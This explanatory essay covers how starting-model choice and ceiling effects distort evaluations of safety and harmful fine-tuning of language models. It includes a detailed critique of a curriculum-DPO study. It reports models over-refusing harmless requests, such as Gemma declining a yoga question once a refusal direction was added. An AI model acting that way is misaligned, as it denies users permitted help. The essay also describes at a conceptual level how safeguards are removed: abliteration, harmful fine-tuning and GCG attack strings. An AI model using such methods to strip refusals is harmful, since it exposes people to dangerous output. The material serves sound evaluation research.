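# Ceiling effects and the choice of starting model in evaluations of adversarial fine-tuning

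## What adversarial fine-tuning is, and how a ceiling hides its effect

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model that changes how it responds to harmful requests. The term covers two opposite practices. Adversarial training shows the model attacks or harmful requests and teaches it to refuse them, so it should refuse more often. Harmful fine-tuning removes refusals the model already gives, either deliberately, by an attacker, or accidentally, through training on something else. Researchers generally test both by sending the same list of harmful requests to the model before training, called the starting model, and to the trained model, then comparing the answers. The starting model limits how large a difference this comparison can show.

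A refusal is an answer that declines the request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, includes 144 from OpenAI's GPT-4o that give no reason, and 72% of these are identical, saying that the model is sorry and can't assist with that request. Newer models vary the wording and give reasons, which probably makes their refusals harder to count by keyword.

Models do not reliably acquire this habit in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text. Developers add it afterwards through safety training, using supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates safe answers to harmful questions, or methods that learn from preferences between answers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes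 a risk for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains its safety-trained model on them, and if some of the examples are harmful, the model can stop refusing harmful requests. Training on harmless data sometimes has the same effect. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), just ten harmful examples pushed the attack success rate of a safety-trained model above 70% on three sets of test requests, and its refusal rate below 30%.

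### Kinds of starting model

Four kinds of starting model are common in these experiments. A pretrained-only model has learned to predict text and has had no instruction or safety training. A safety-trained model is a released chat model that refuses harmful requests. An abliterated model is a safety-trained model whose weights or internal activations have been edited to remove most of its refusals. A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions without learning to refuse. Models that do not refuse also differ from released chat models in other ways, depending on how they were made.

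Papers often call the starting model the "base model", but they use the phrase for different kinds of model. Huang and colleagues use it for the pretrained-only version of Llama2-7B, which they chose so that they could do the safety training themselves. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both pretrained-only models and finished chat models that are then fine-tuned. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses it for both abliterated models and the original releases of those models. A reader who sees "base model" in a results table therefore cannot tell whether the model refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing. "Starting model" avoids this ambiguity because it means whichever model the experiment fine-tunes.

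### What the rates count

The harmful response rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. The attack success rate is the same share measured under attack. The attack can be something added to the requests, such as a string of characters that tends to break refusals, or it can be harmful fine-tuning done before the test. A judge, usually another language model, decides which answers count as harmful.

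The same model can score near zero under one counting rule and near the top of the scale under another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that attack success rates generally count goals rather than attempts, so in some studies a request counts as a success if any one of many tries gets through. One study they examined used 392 answers per request. With that many tries, a request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once. They also sent 160 requests with no attack to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of sampling turned up. The judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests.

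A model's refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of how harmful its answers are. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same answers with one judge for compliance and another for harm. Compliance was generally higher, because models sometimes engage with a harmful request without saying anything harmful. Conversely, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that still refused many requests but gave more toxic answers to some that it did not refuse. A model's refusal rate can stay near its maximum while the answers it does give get worse.

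Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, typically ones that look harmful. A standard example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. Safety training that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more of these. Researchers measure over-refusal with separate lists of requests. The two main ones are XSTest, with 250 handwritten requests, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 (*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, 2026). Any study of adversarial training needs such a list, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero.

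All these rates need to be compared with those of a control arm, a model that gets the same training except for the feature under test. Kumar and colleagues test a training schedule that moves from easy examples to hard ones, and their control arm is ordinary DPO on the same data in random order. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares three defences against harmful fine-tuning but includes no undefended model, and it acknowledges that its results therefore rank the defences but do not show what each adds to standard safety training. The control arm also has to be given the same test and scored by the same counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues liken using different tests or counting rules to running a drug trial that compares two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

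### Ceilings, floors and headroom

A ceiling effect occurs when many scores are at or near the highest value a test can record, which hides differences between them. If half a class gets full marks on an exam, the teacher knows those students have reached the standard but can't rank them. A floor effect is the same problem at the lowest value. When a model refuses every harmful request in a test, either term can apply, because the refusal rate is at its ceiling and the harmful response rate is at its floor.

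Headroom is the distance between a model's score and the limit towards which the training should move it, so it depends on the direction of the training as well as on the model. Suppose a released chat model gives harmful answers to 2 of 100 test requests. Adversarial training can remove at most 2 harmful answers, while harmful fine-tuning can add up to 98. This model is therefore a nearly useless starting point for showing that a training method increases refusal, but an excellent one for showing that a method destroys it. The reverse is true of an abliterated model that answers 95 of the 100 requests harmfully.

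Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured harmful response rates of 5.1%, 6.8%, 9.4% and 27.0% in four chat models before any fine-tuning. After the models were trained on harmless school mathematics problems, the three lower rates rose slightly, to 6.9%, 7.0% and 11.2%, while the highest fell to 8.5%. The models differ in other ways, so the higher starting rate may not be the reason for the fall, but only that model started high enough to drop by more than 18 points.

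Some apparent headroom comes from harmless requests or misclassified responses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, on which the tested models had rates of 31% to 52% without any attack, and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering those breaks no sensible policy, so a method that improves its score by refusing them has only added over-refusal. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting technique for ethical reasoning, reports low refusal rates for Anthropic's models on a set of 100 unsafe requests, but the models had pointed users to support resources without complying, and the classifier had counted that as engagement.

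Judge errors also move the floor itself. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected reading as follows, where α is the true harmful response rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags:

expected reading = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If α is zero, the reading equals the FPR. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A model that never gives a harmful answer still scores 5%, and a true fall from 2% to 1% appears as a fall from 6.7% to about 5.9%. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the formula multiplies any true difference between them by TPR minus FPR, which shrinks it. But the error rates may differ. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet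 the readings are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions. This is a particular worry when comparing starting models, whose answers can differ a good deal in style.

### Three ways to state an effect

Even with a perfect judge, the size of an effect depends on the scale used to measure it. The simplest scale is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction divides that difference by the starting rate. A third scale is the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) for a rate p. Unlike changes in percentage points, changes in log-odds are not squeezed near 0% and 100%.

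Suppose a method always halves the odds of a harmful answer. A starting model with a harmful response rate of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, a rate of 66.7%. A starting model with a rate of 2% has odds of 1 to 49, which become 1 to 98, a rate of about 1%. The method has the same effect on both models on the log-odds scale, but the harmful response rate falls by about 13 percentage points for the first model and about 1 point for the second.

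| Starting rate | Rate after halving the odds | Fall in percentage points | Relative reduction | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 | 4.8% | −0.69 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 16.7% | −0.69 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 49.5% | −0.69 |

Measured in percentage points, this method's effect is largest in the middle of the scale, with a maximum drop of about 17 points from a starting rate near 59%. So a model that answers nearly everything is not the ideal starting point either, at least for a method of modest strength. Measured as a relative reduction, the effect looks largest among these cases at a starting rate of 2%, where the method prevents one harmful answer per hundred prompts.

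The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points show how many fewer harmful answers users will receive. Log-odds are more useful for judging whether a method works equally well on two starting models, but this comparison assumes that training multiplies the odds, a convenient assumption that the data may contradict. Log-odds also have no finite value at exactly 0%, and close to 0% every scale depends on a handful of harmful answers, so a few more or fewer can change the result.

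### What a null result can mean

In this setting, a null result means that the trained model scores no differently from its control arm. There are at least three possible causes. The method may do nothing, it may change the model in a way the test cannot detect, or the starting model may already have what the method teaches.

Both arms can have a harmful response rate near zero either because the test is too easy or because the starting model already has what the method teaches. If the test is too easy, the arms would behave differently under some attack that nobody tried, whereas if the starting model has nothing left to learn, they would behave alike under that attack too.

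The test can also fail away from the floor. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, it became safer than its starting model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Training on multiple-choice questions made a small Qwen model answer safety questions with single letters, and the judge flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. An average over test sets that disagree could show no change, and false alarms like these could cancel out a real improvement in the score.

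PCI Registered Reports tries to rule these problems out in advance. It reviews study plans before the researchers have results, and asks whether they have planned checks such as positive controls and tests for floor or ceiling effects. In a fine-tuning experiment, a positive control could be a model already known to refuse less than the starting model. If both models get the same score, the test can't show whether a new method works. *Narration-of-Thought* had two tests where scores were already saturated, and reports them as contingencies registered beforehand "rather than as evidence against the intervention". That seems right, though such results aren't evidence for the method either.

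Two further experiments would largely explain a null result. Researchers can first compare the adversarially fine-tuned model and the control again, using a harder test or a finer measure, such as the probability each model assigns to a harmful answer, which can change even when every sampled answer is still a refusal. If the models now differ, the method had an effect that the original test missed. If they don't, researchers can repeat the training for both from a starting model that seldom refuses. A difference then suggests that the method works and that the original starting model already had what it teaches. If there is still no difference, the method probably does nothing, at least with that data and model size.

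Neither run is conclusive, and more than one cause may be at work. A harder attack may succeed on nearly every request in both arms, which replaces a floor with a ceiling, so the test needs a difficulty at which the control arm fails some of the time. A starting model that seldom refuses usually differs from the original in other ways too, so a gap that appears only with that model may be partly due to those other differences.

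## The same training method from two starts: curriculum learning for safety (2026)

In May 2026 Kumar and colleagues published an experiment on training models to refuse harmful requests. The revised version tests the same method on two kinds of starting model. They trained abliterated versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, once with ordinary DPO and once with their own easy-to-hard schedule, then did the same with the released, safety-trained versions. For the abliterated models, the schedule cut the average harmful response rate by more than half compared with ordinary DPO. For the released models, the rate was already so low that the schedule could reduce it very little.

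### How the training works

DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same request, here one safe and one unsafe. It raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one, and measures the change against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss, which training tries to make small, is for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(safe)/p_ref(safe)) − log(p(unsafe)/p_ref(unsafe))])

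Here p and p_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to an answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss discourages drift from the reference. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so the bracket is zero for every pair, even if the model already strongly prefers the safe answer. DPO therefore still updates a model that already refuses, although the change may not appear in a count of harmful answers.

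The new schedule, called Staged-Competence, changes both the reference model and the order of the training pairs. The starting model first answers every training request. A pair counts as easy if that answer resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one, and as hard if the reverse is true. Kumar and colleagues sort the pairs into three equal groups by difficulty and train on one group at a time, gradually adding the harder pairs within each group. After each group, the current model becomes the new reference. The control, ordinary DPO, keeps one fixed reference and takes the same total number of steps.

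The starting model's own answers determine how difficult each pair is, so changing the starting model also changes the curriculum. A released model that refuses most requests probably gives answers close to the safe one for nearly every pair, so the pairs differ less in difficulty. If the curriculum helps less when training starts from a released model, a less informative ordering could be part of the reason.

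### Results from the abliterated start

The main tests were three lists of harmful requests, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Before training, the abliterated models had harmful response rates of 73% to 94%. The average over models and benchmarks was 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. These are averages over three training runs that differ only in their random seeds. Under five kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 37% with standard DPO and 21% with Staged-Competence.

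Over-refusal on XSTest stayed between 0% and about 1% on all three models, so the gain did not come from refusing everything. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.9 to 3.0 points lower with the schedule than with standard DPO.

The paper's first version reported single runs and a larger average fall in the harmful response rate, 16 points instead of 13.6. Some individual results changed much more. On SORRY-Bench, the Qwen model trained with Staged-Competence scored 8.9% in the first version and 18.4% in the revision, which averaged three seeds. The revision also changed how the data were split, so chance in training may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is still a reason to be careful with any single run.

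### Results from the released start

For the released models, Kumar and colleagues kept the training settings the same and changed only the starting model. Each cell below gives the harmful response rate after standard DPO, then the rate after Staged-Competence. Each rate comes from a single run.

| Released model | AdvBench | SORRY-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 6.7% → 3.8% | 0.7% → 0.0% |
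| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% → 0.0% | 5.3% → 4.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.2% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 3.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |

By the paper's count, standard DPO is already at or near zero in five of these nine pairs. A sixth, LLaMA on HEx-PHI, is at 0.7%. On AdvBench and HEx-PHI together, the three models trained with standard DPO gave about five harmful answers. Staged-Competence removed all of them, the best possible result, but five answers are too few to estimate the size of an effect. Any estimate therefore has to come from SORRY-Bench.

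| SORRY-Bench | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Fall in points | Relative reduction | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, abliterated | 28.9% | 20.6% | 8.3 | 29% | −0.45 |
| LLaMA, released | 6.7% | 3.8% | 2.9 | 43% | −0.60 |
| Qwen, abliterated | 35.2% | 18.4% | 16.8 | 48% | −0.88 |
| Qwen, released | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 | 8% | −0.09 |

For LLaMA, which start shows the larger effect depends on the scale. The schedule removed fewer percentage points from the released start, but it removed a larger share of the harmful answers the model gave before training and moved the log-odds further. For Qwen, the effect from the released start nearly vanishes on every scale. The rates for Yi also suggest a smaller effect from the released start. In the paper's first version, the schedule took the abliterated model from 16.2% to 4.2%, a change in log-odds of −1.48, and the released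 model from 5.1% to 3.3%, a change of −0.45.

If the schedule multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor from either start, then, based on the released models' results after standard DPO, LLaMA would have given about 20 harmful answers on SORRY-Bench and Qwen about 10. They gave 17 and 22. LLaMA's results therefore fit a constant effect that looks small near the floor, but Qwen's do not. The two Qwen starts also differ in more than refusal, because the abliterated one, from Guelmez's *JOSIEFIED Model Family*, was fine-tuned further after abliteration.

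### Whether the small differences exceed chance

SORRY-Bench exists in two sizes, so converting the percentages into numbers of answers depends on which one Kumar and colleagues used. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The first version of the paper, also from 2024, had 450 requests in 45 categories. None of the six rates for the released models is possible with 440 requests. For example, no number of harmful answers gives 6.7%, because 29 would be 6.6% and 30 would be 6.8%. All six rates match whole numbers out of 450, so they almost certainly used the older list.

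The released LLaMA gave 30 harmful answers on that list after standard DPO and 17 after Staged-Competence. If these were independent samples, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But both models answered the same requests, so the probability depends on how many requests drew harmful answers from both. If all 17 requests were also among the 30, Staged-Competence eliminated 13 harmful answers and added none, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tries. If the two sets had no request in common, the probability would be about 8%. The totals fit either case, but considerable overlap seems likely because models from the same start tend to fail on the same requests.

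Yi's harmful answers fell from 23 to 15. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. If the 15 requests that drew harmful answers were all among the 23, chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. Qwen's fell from 24 to 22, a difference that could be due to chance under any assumption about overlap. Across the three models, harmful answers fell 30%, from 77 to 54. That total favours the schedule, but it counts the same 450 requests three times.

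These calculations account only for variation from the choice of requests. Training with another seed could also change the rates, and the released models have only one run per cell. The abliterated runs give a rough idea of how much rates vary between seeds. Under GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, the Yi models trained with Staged-Competence had a success rate of 2.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across seeds. If SORRY-Bench rates for the released models vary by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. LLaMA's gap of 2.9 points would then be suggestive, but Yi's gap of 1.8 points would be within the ordinary variation between runs.

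The judge is another source of error. Kumar and colleagues had two authors label 200 answers without seeing which model had written them. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 93% of the time, the best of four judges, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers that it had passed as safe. They infer that their rates are mild underestimates. That is less reassuring near the floor, because 13 of the 100 labelled answers that the judge had passed were harmful. All 200 answers came from the abliterated start, before or after training, and released models probably produce fewer borderline answers. But if the judge wrongly passed even 2% of a released model's answers, it would have missed eight or nine harmful ones per run, which is about the difference between the two Yi runs.

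### Headroom after the control training

The experiment with abliterated models shows that a high starting rate does not guarantee enough room to compare two training methods. On AdvBench, the abliterated Yi model started at 73.1%, and standard DPO, the control arm, brought it down to 2.1%. Staged-Competence could therefore improve on the control arm by at most 2.1 points. The control arm's final rate determines the room for improvement, and the starting rate is only an upper limit on that room if training works at all.

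Qwen also started high on AdvBench in the first version's single runs, at 94.2%, but standard DPO left it at 38.5% and Staged-Competence left it at 0.4%. The schedule looks far more effective on Qwen than on Yi, but it could hardly have shown a benefit on Yi, however good it was.

The attacks revealed a difference between the two training methods that the AdvBench results had hidden. Averaged over the five kinds of attack, Yi's attack success rate was 30.8% after standard DPO and 8.8% after Staged-Competence. This 22-point gap is the largest of the three models, although Yi's AdvBench results left room for a gap of only two points.

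Headroom also complicates the paper's claim that the schedule becomes more valuable as model size grows. On Qwen models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, its average advantage over standard DPO was 1.5, 13 and 29 points. But the models trained with Staged-Competence had rates of 2% to 8% at every size, and the advantage grew because standard DPO did much worse on the larger models. At the smallest size, standard DPO finished below 10%, so an advantage of 29 points was impossible there. The results show that standard DPO worked less well on the larger Qwen models, but not that the schedule itself works better on them.

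Room for improvement does not guarantee an effect either. When Kumar and colleagues trained on a larger and noisier collection of pairs, standard DPO left the abliterated LLaMA at 72.2% and Qwen at 58.5%. Staged-Competence brought Qwen down to 23.2% but LLaMA only to 65.6%. A ceiling or floor effect cannot explain LLaMA's much smaller gain, because LLaMA had more room to improve than Qwen.

The released models may have had the same problem as Yi. Kumar and colleagues write that these models already refuse almost everything in their tests, but they report rates only after training. Xie and colleagues found that the released LLaMA-3-8B complied with 22% of their 440 requests. They used a different judge, which counted any substantial help with the request, so the number may not carry over. If it does, standard DPO, the control arm, cut the released model's compliance from 22% to 6.7%, which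 left little room for the other arm to do better. Testing the released models before training, with the same judge, would settle this with little extra work.

Some of the remaining room for improvement on SORRY-Bench may not be real either. Xie and colleagues report that most models answer its requests for legal advice. The dataset card, *sorry bench 202503*, allows users to leave out categories they consider permissible, such as legal advice and advice on adult content. Each category has ten requests, so two such categories could account for up to 20 of the 22 answers that Qwen still gave after Staged-Competence. Whether they do is unknown, but the abliterated models show that as a model gets safer, more of the requests it still answers are ones it arguably should answer. When Kumar and colleagues sorted their test requests by type of harm, 4.4% fell into a "not clearly harmful" group. Their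 rates imply that this group accounted for about a tenth of the harmful answers after standard DPO and a quarter after Staged-Competence. Stanford AIMS's *SORRY-Bench* entry, in a database of AI measurements, marks the benchmark as saturated.

### Whether the method transfers

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the released models left little headroom, but read the result as "confirmation that the curriculum transfers" to models with existing safety training. Results with so little headroom do not support that reading, because in the cells where standard DPO is already at zero, a curriculum that added nothing would have produced the same numbers.

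There is still a case for the staged schedule. Staged-Competence did better in seven of the nine cells and tied at zero in the other two. The cells are not independent, since they come from three pairs of trained models. If the schedule made no difference, Staged-Competence would still come out ahead on all three models about one time in eight. But the differences are in the expected direction, and LLaMA's improvement is as large as we would expect from the abliterated result.

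Reward accuracy provides a better argument because it still had room to improve. It is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one. From the released start, Staged-Competence raised it from 90.4% to 92.7% on LLaMA, from 89.9% to 91.2% on Qwen and from 87.9% to 89.2% on Yi. The average gain is 1.6 points, against 1.8 from the abliterated start, so some of the schedule's effect seems to carry over.

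A gain in reward accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned to refuse or become safer. After standard DPO, the released models score only 1.5 to 4.3 points higher on reward accuracy than the abliterated ones, although their harmful response rates differ widely. Another schedule in the paper, Curri-DPO, has the same three stages as Staged-Competence but shuffles the pairs within each. It slightly beat Staged-Competence on reward accuracy for Qwen, yet in single runs reported in the paper's first version, it left Qwen with harmful response rates of 21% to 25%, against 0.4% to 9% for Staged-Competence.

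The benefit might also plausibly be smaller when training starts from a released model. From the abliterated start, standard DPO did worst on kinds of request that were rare in the training data. The harmful response rate was 29.7% in categories that made up less than 5% of that data and 16.5% in the others. Staged-Competence reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, so its larger gain in percentage points came where the model had to extend refusal to unfamiliar requests. A released model has probably already learned to refuse many of those requests from its developer's much broader safety training. If so, the schedule would add less, and a better test would find a smaller effect.

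On released models, the schedule did no visible harm to refusal on these three lists, and it may have helped LLaMA and perhaps Yi, but this evidence is too limited to show transfer. Kumar and colleagues measured over-refusal and attack success only from the abliterated start. A developer who wants to apply the schedule to a released chat model would need both measurements from the released start.

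Running the missing attack tests would be the quickest way to learn more, since such tests have already distinguished the two Yi models, which AdvBench could not. One of the tests needs almost no preparation, because Kumar and colleagues optimised their GCG strings on the released models. Adding two seeds for each released model under both methods would require 12 more runs. The paper's main experiments took 450 to 600 GPU-hours for 45 runs, including evaluation, so the extra runs would take roughly 120 to 160 GPU-hours.

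## How starting models that do not refuse are obtained, and what else changes in them

Kumar and colleagues started from abliterated models, which left room to measure the effect of their training schedule. Researchers can get the same room by starting from a pretrained-only model, a helpful-only model, or a released chat model that they have trained to stop refusing. All of these models also differ from released models in ways besides refusal, and those differences can change how they respond to safety training.

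### Pretrained-only models

Pretrained-only models already refuse some requests, even though nobody has yet taught them to, so they are a less clean starting point than they appear. Given 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, the pretrained-only versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. These rates are approximate because they come from a search for opening phrases such as "I cannot".

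Researchers disagree about why some pretrained models refuse harmful requests. Some suspect that the cause is chat data in the pretraining text. Web pages collected after the release of ChatGPT contain some of its refusals, and developers may add similar material. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, says that Alibaba included instruction-following examples in the pretraining data and used earlier Qwen models to help write some of the text. Google filtered unsafe passages out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which may have left fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests.

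LLaMA 1 doesn't fit this explanation well. Its pretraining data predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the requests. Pythia-12B, trained on an older public text collection called the Pile, refused 13%. People online often write that they can't help or don't know how, and a model could learn to refuse from such text. The prompt may also contribute, since a refusal is a plausible continuation of a text in which an "assistant" receives a harmful instruction. LLaMA 1's refusals are shorter and blunter than a chat model's, and many are statements that it doesn't understand the request or can't do it. Ordinary text may therefore produce some refusals, and chat data may make them more frequent and more polished, but these models differ too much in size and training to separate the two causes.

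The wording of the prompt matters at least as much to an experiment as the cause. Pythia's 13% came from a prompt that only labelled the user and the assistant. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, the same model refused every harmful request. A researcher could therefore report plenty of headroom or none from the same weights, depending on the prompt.

Low refusal doesn't guarantee a high harmful response rate either. Pythia often produced nonsense, which a keyword search counts as not refusing but a judge of harm should count as harmless. Adversarial training can't reduce the harmful response rate much if the starting model's incoherence already keeps it low.

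Researchers usually deal with this by first using harmless examples to teach the model to follow instructions. This doesn't always produce a model that complies with harmful requests. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a June 2026 study from the research training programmes MATS and Anthropic Fellows, describes pretrained-only models that were then trained only on harmless mathematics conversations. They learned to follow instructions on other topics too, but some often refused harmful requests.

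### Abliterated models

Abliteration is based on the finding that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Activations are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a request, and each layer's list of them can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in all 13 chat models they studied, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the activations made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction is a cause of refusal and not just a sign of it.

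An abliterated model may still refuse some harmful requests. On 159 such requests, the abliterated Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama 2 70B the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%, so an experimenter who abliterates it but keeps the default system prompt still starts with a success rate near zero. Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed, at 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one.

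How a developer trains a model may also affect how much of its refusal survives abliteration. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 that were pretrained with different combinations of safety material: text that a classifier had rated safe, unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, tags that mark harmful content, and example refusals. Each version answered 50 harmful requests before and after abliteration. The version with only safe text and rewritten passages refused the most requests before abliteration but lost many of those refusals afterward. The version with all four kinds of material lost the fewest.

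Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that varied safety data spreads safety across many internal features, so that erasing one direction does less damage. That is plausible, but their edit may also have erased the wrong direction in some models. As the paper describes it, their direction reflects how activations vary within the harmful requests and within the harmless ones, whereas Arditi and colleagues used the difference between the two groups. Agnihotri and colleagues' edit had no effect on a Qwen3 model, but Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, adapted Arditi and colleagues' code and cut Qwen3-4B's refusal rate from 99.4% to 38.7%. A SmolLM2 version that withstood the first edit might therefore still be vulnerable to Arditi and colleagues' method.

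Abliteration can also remove refusals without changing the slant of the answers. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* tests Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The released model refused 21% of the questions and gave the party's framing on 72.5%. The abliterated version refused none and gave the party's framing on 96.5%, so nearly all the questions that the released model had refused now got a slanted answer.

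### Models with their refusals trained away

Harmful fine-tuning also produces a model with headroom. Halloran compared it with abliteration on three models that Halloran describes as ordinary chat models and three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models were tested on StrongREJECT, a list of about 300 harmful requests. Each cell gives the share of these requests that the model refused.

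| Model | Released | Refusals trained away | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration reduced refusal about equally on average, to 31% and 32%, and each left less refusal than the other in three of the six models. But abliteration was less predictable, leaving refusal rates from 10% to 71%. It barely worked on the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, so a researcher can't assume that an abliterated model has headroom without testing it.

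The third row may contain a different kind of starting model. Halloran calls Qwen2.5-14B instruction-tuned, but the table of models lists it under Alibaba's name for the pretrained-only release. It scored 54.6% on a test of instruction following, while the two chat models scored 86.8% and 79.9%. Its lower score would also fit a pretrained-only model. If it is one, its 80.5% refusal rate is an example of frequent refusal before any safety training.

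Fine-tuning and abliteration differ much more in their side effects. In Halloran's tests, fine-tuning raised the rate of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) by 8.9 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and by 41.2 points on TofuEval, which checks meeting summaries against the transcripts. Abliteration raised the rate on TruthfulQA by 3.6 points and lowered it on TofuEval by 1.7 points. Across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, fine-tuned models lost an average of 13.4% of their original scores, while abliterated models lost 2.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score fell from 79.9% to 30.9% after fine-tuning but was 80.3% after abliteration.

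Much of this damage probably comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from the loss of refusal. Most of Halloran's fine-tuning data was harmless text from books, and a model trained to continue book passages may get worse at following instructions whether or not it also learns to comply with harmful requests. Halloran did not train a control model on the harmless text alone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) does include models fine-tuned on harmless data, and their answers to trivia questions also got worse. Its fine-tuned Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 points below the originals, with smaller losses at larger sizes, while abliterated models stayed close to the originals.

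If this damage leaves the starting model worse at following instructions, later adversarial safety training that teaches a clear question-and-answer format can raise its scores without teaching it anything about harm. Incoherent answers can also hide harmful intent from a judge, which lowers the harmful response rate and reduces the headroom the researcher wanted.

Halloran also trained the abliterated models further on 243,000 instruction-following examples chosen for general quality rather than safety. By Halloran's measure, this recovered 40.5% to 69.8% of refusal in the three chat models, and one reasoning model then refused more than its released version. Hallucination rates and general ability changed little. Halloran didn't repeat this on the models that had been trained not to refuse, so the experiment can't show whether abliteration or training is easier to reverse. When adversarial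 fine-tuning starts from an abliterated model, some of the improvement may come from almost any further training. A control arm trained on harmless data would show how much.

### The safety gap as a measure of what removal reveals

Dombrowski and colleagues work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and built their software to measure how dangerous an open model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. They call a model's capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference in this capacity between the model without its safeguards and the released model. Since no public test measures the capacity directly, they estimate it as a product:

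effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is measured with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless but related to dangerous knowledge. The software records which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so even a model that would refuse to answer gets a score. Compliance is measured with a separate list of openly harmful requests. On the biology tests, released Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception and complied much more often even as released. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy.

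The safety gap grew with model size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, as accuracy rose from about 55% to 85%. If removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the gap is about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest, even though refusal fell by the same amount in both. A large safety gap can therefore reflect what a model knows as much as how well it refused. A researcher choosing a starting model for adversarial training should look at the compliance rate, because it shows how much room there is for compliance to change.

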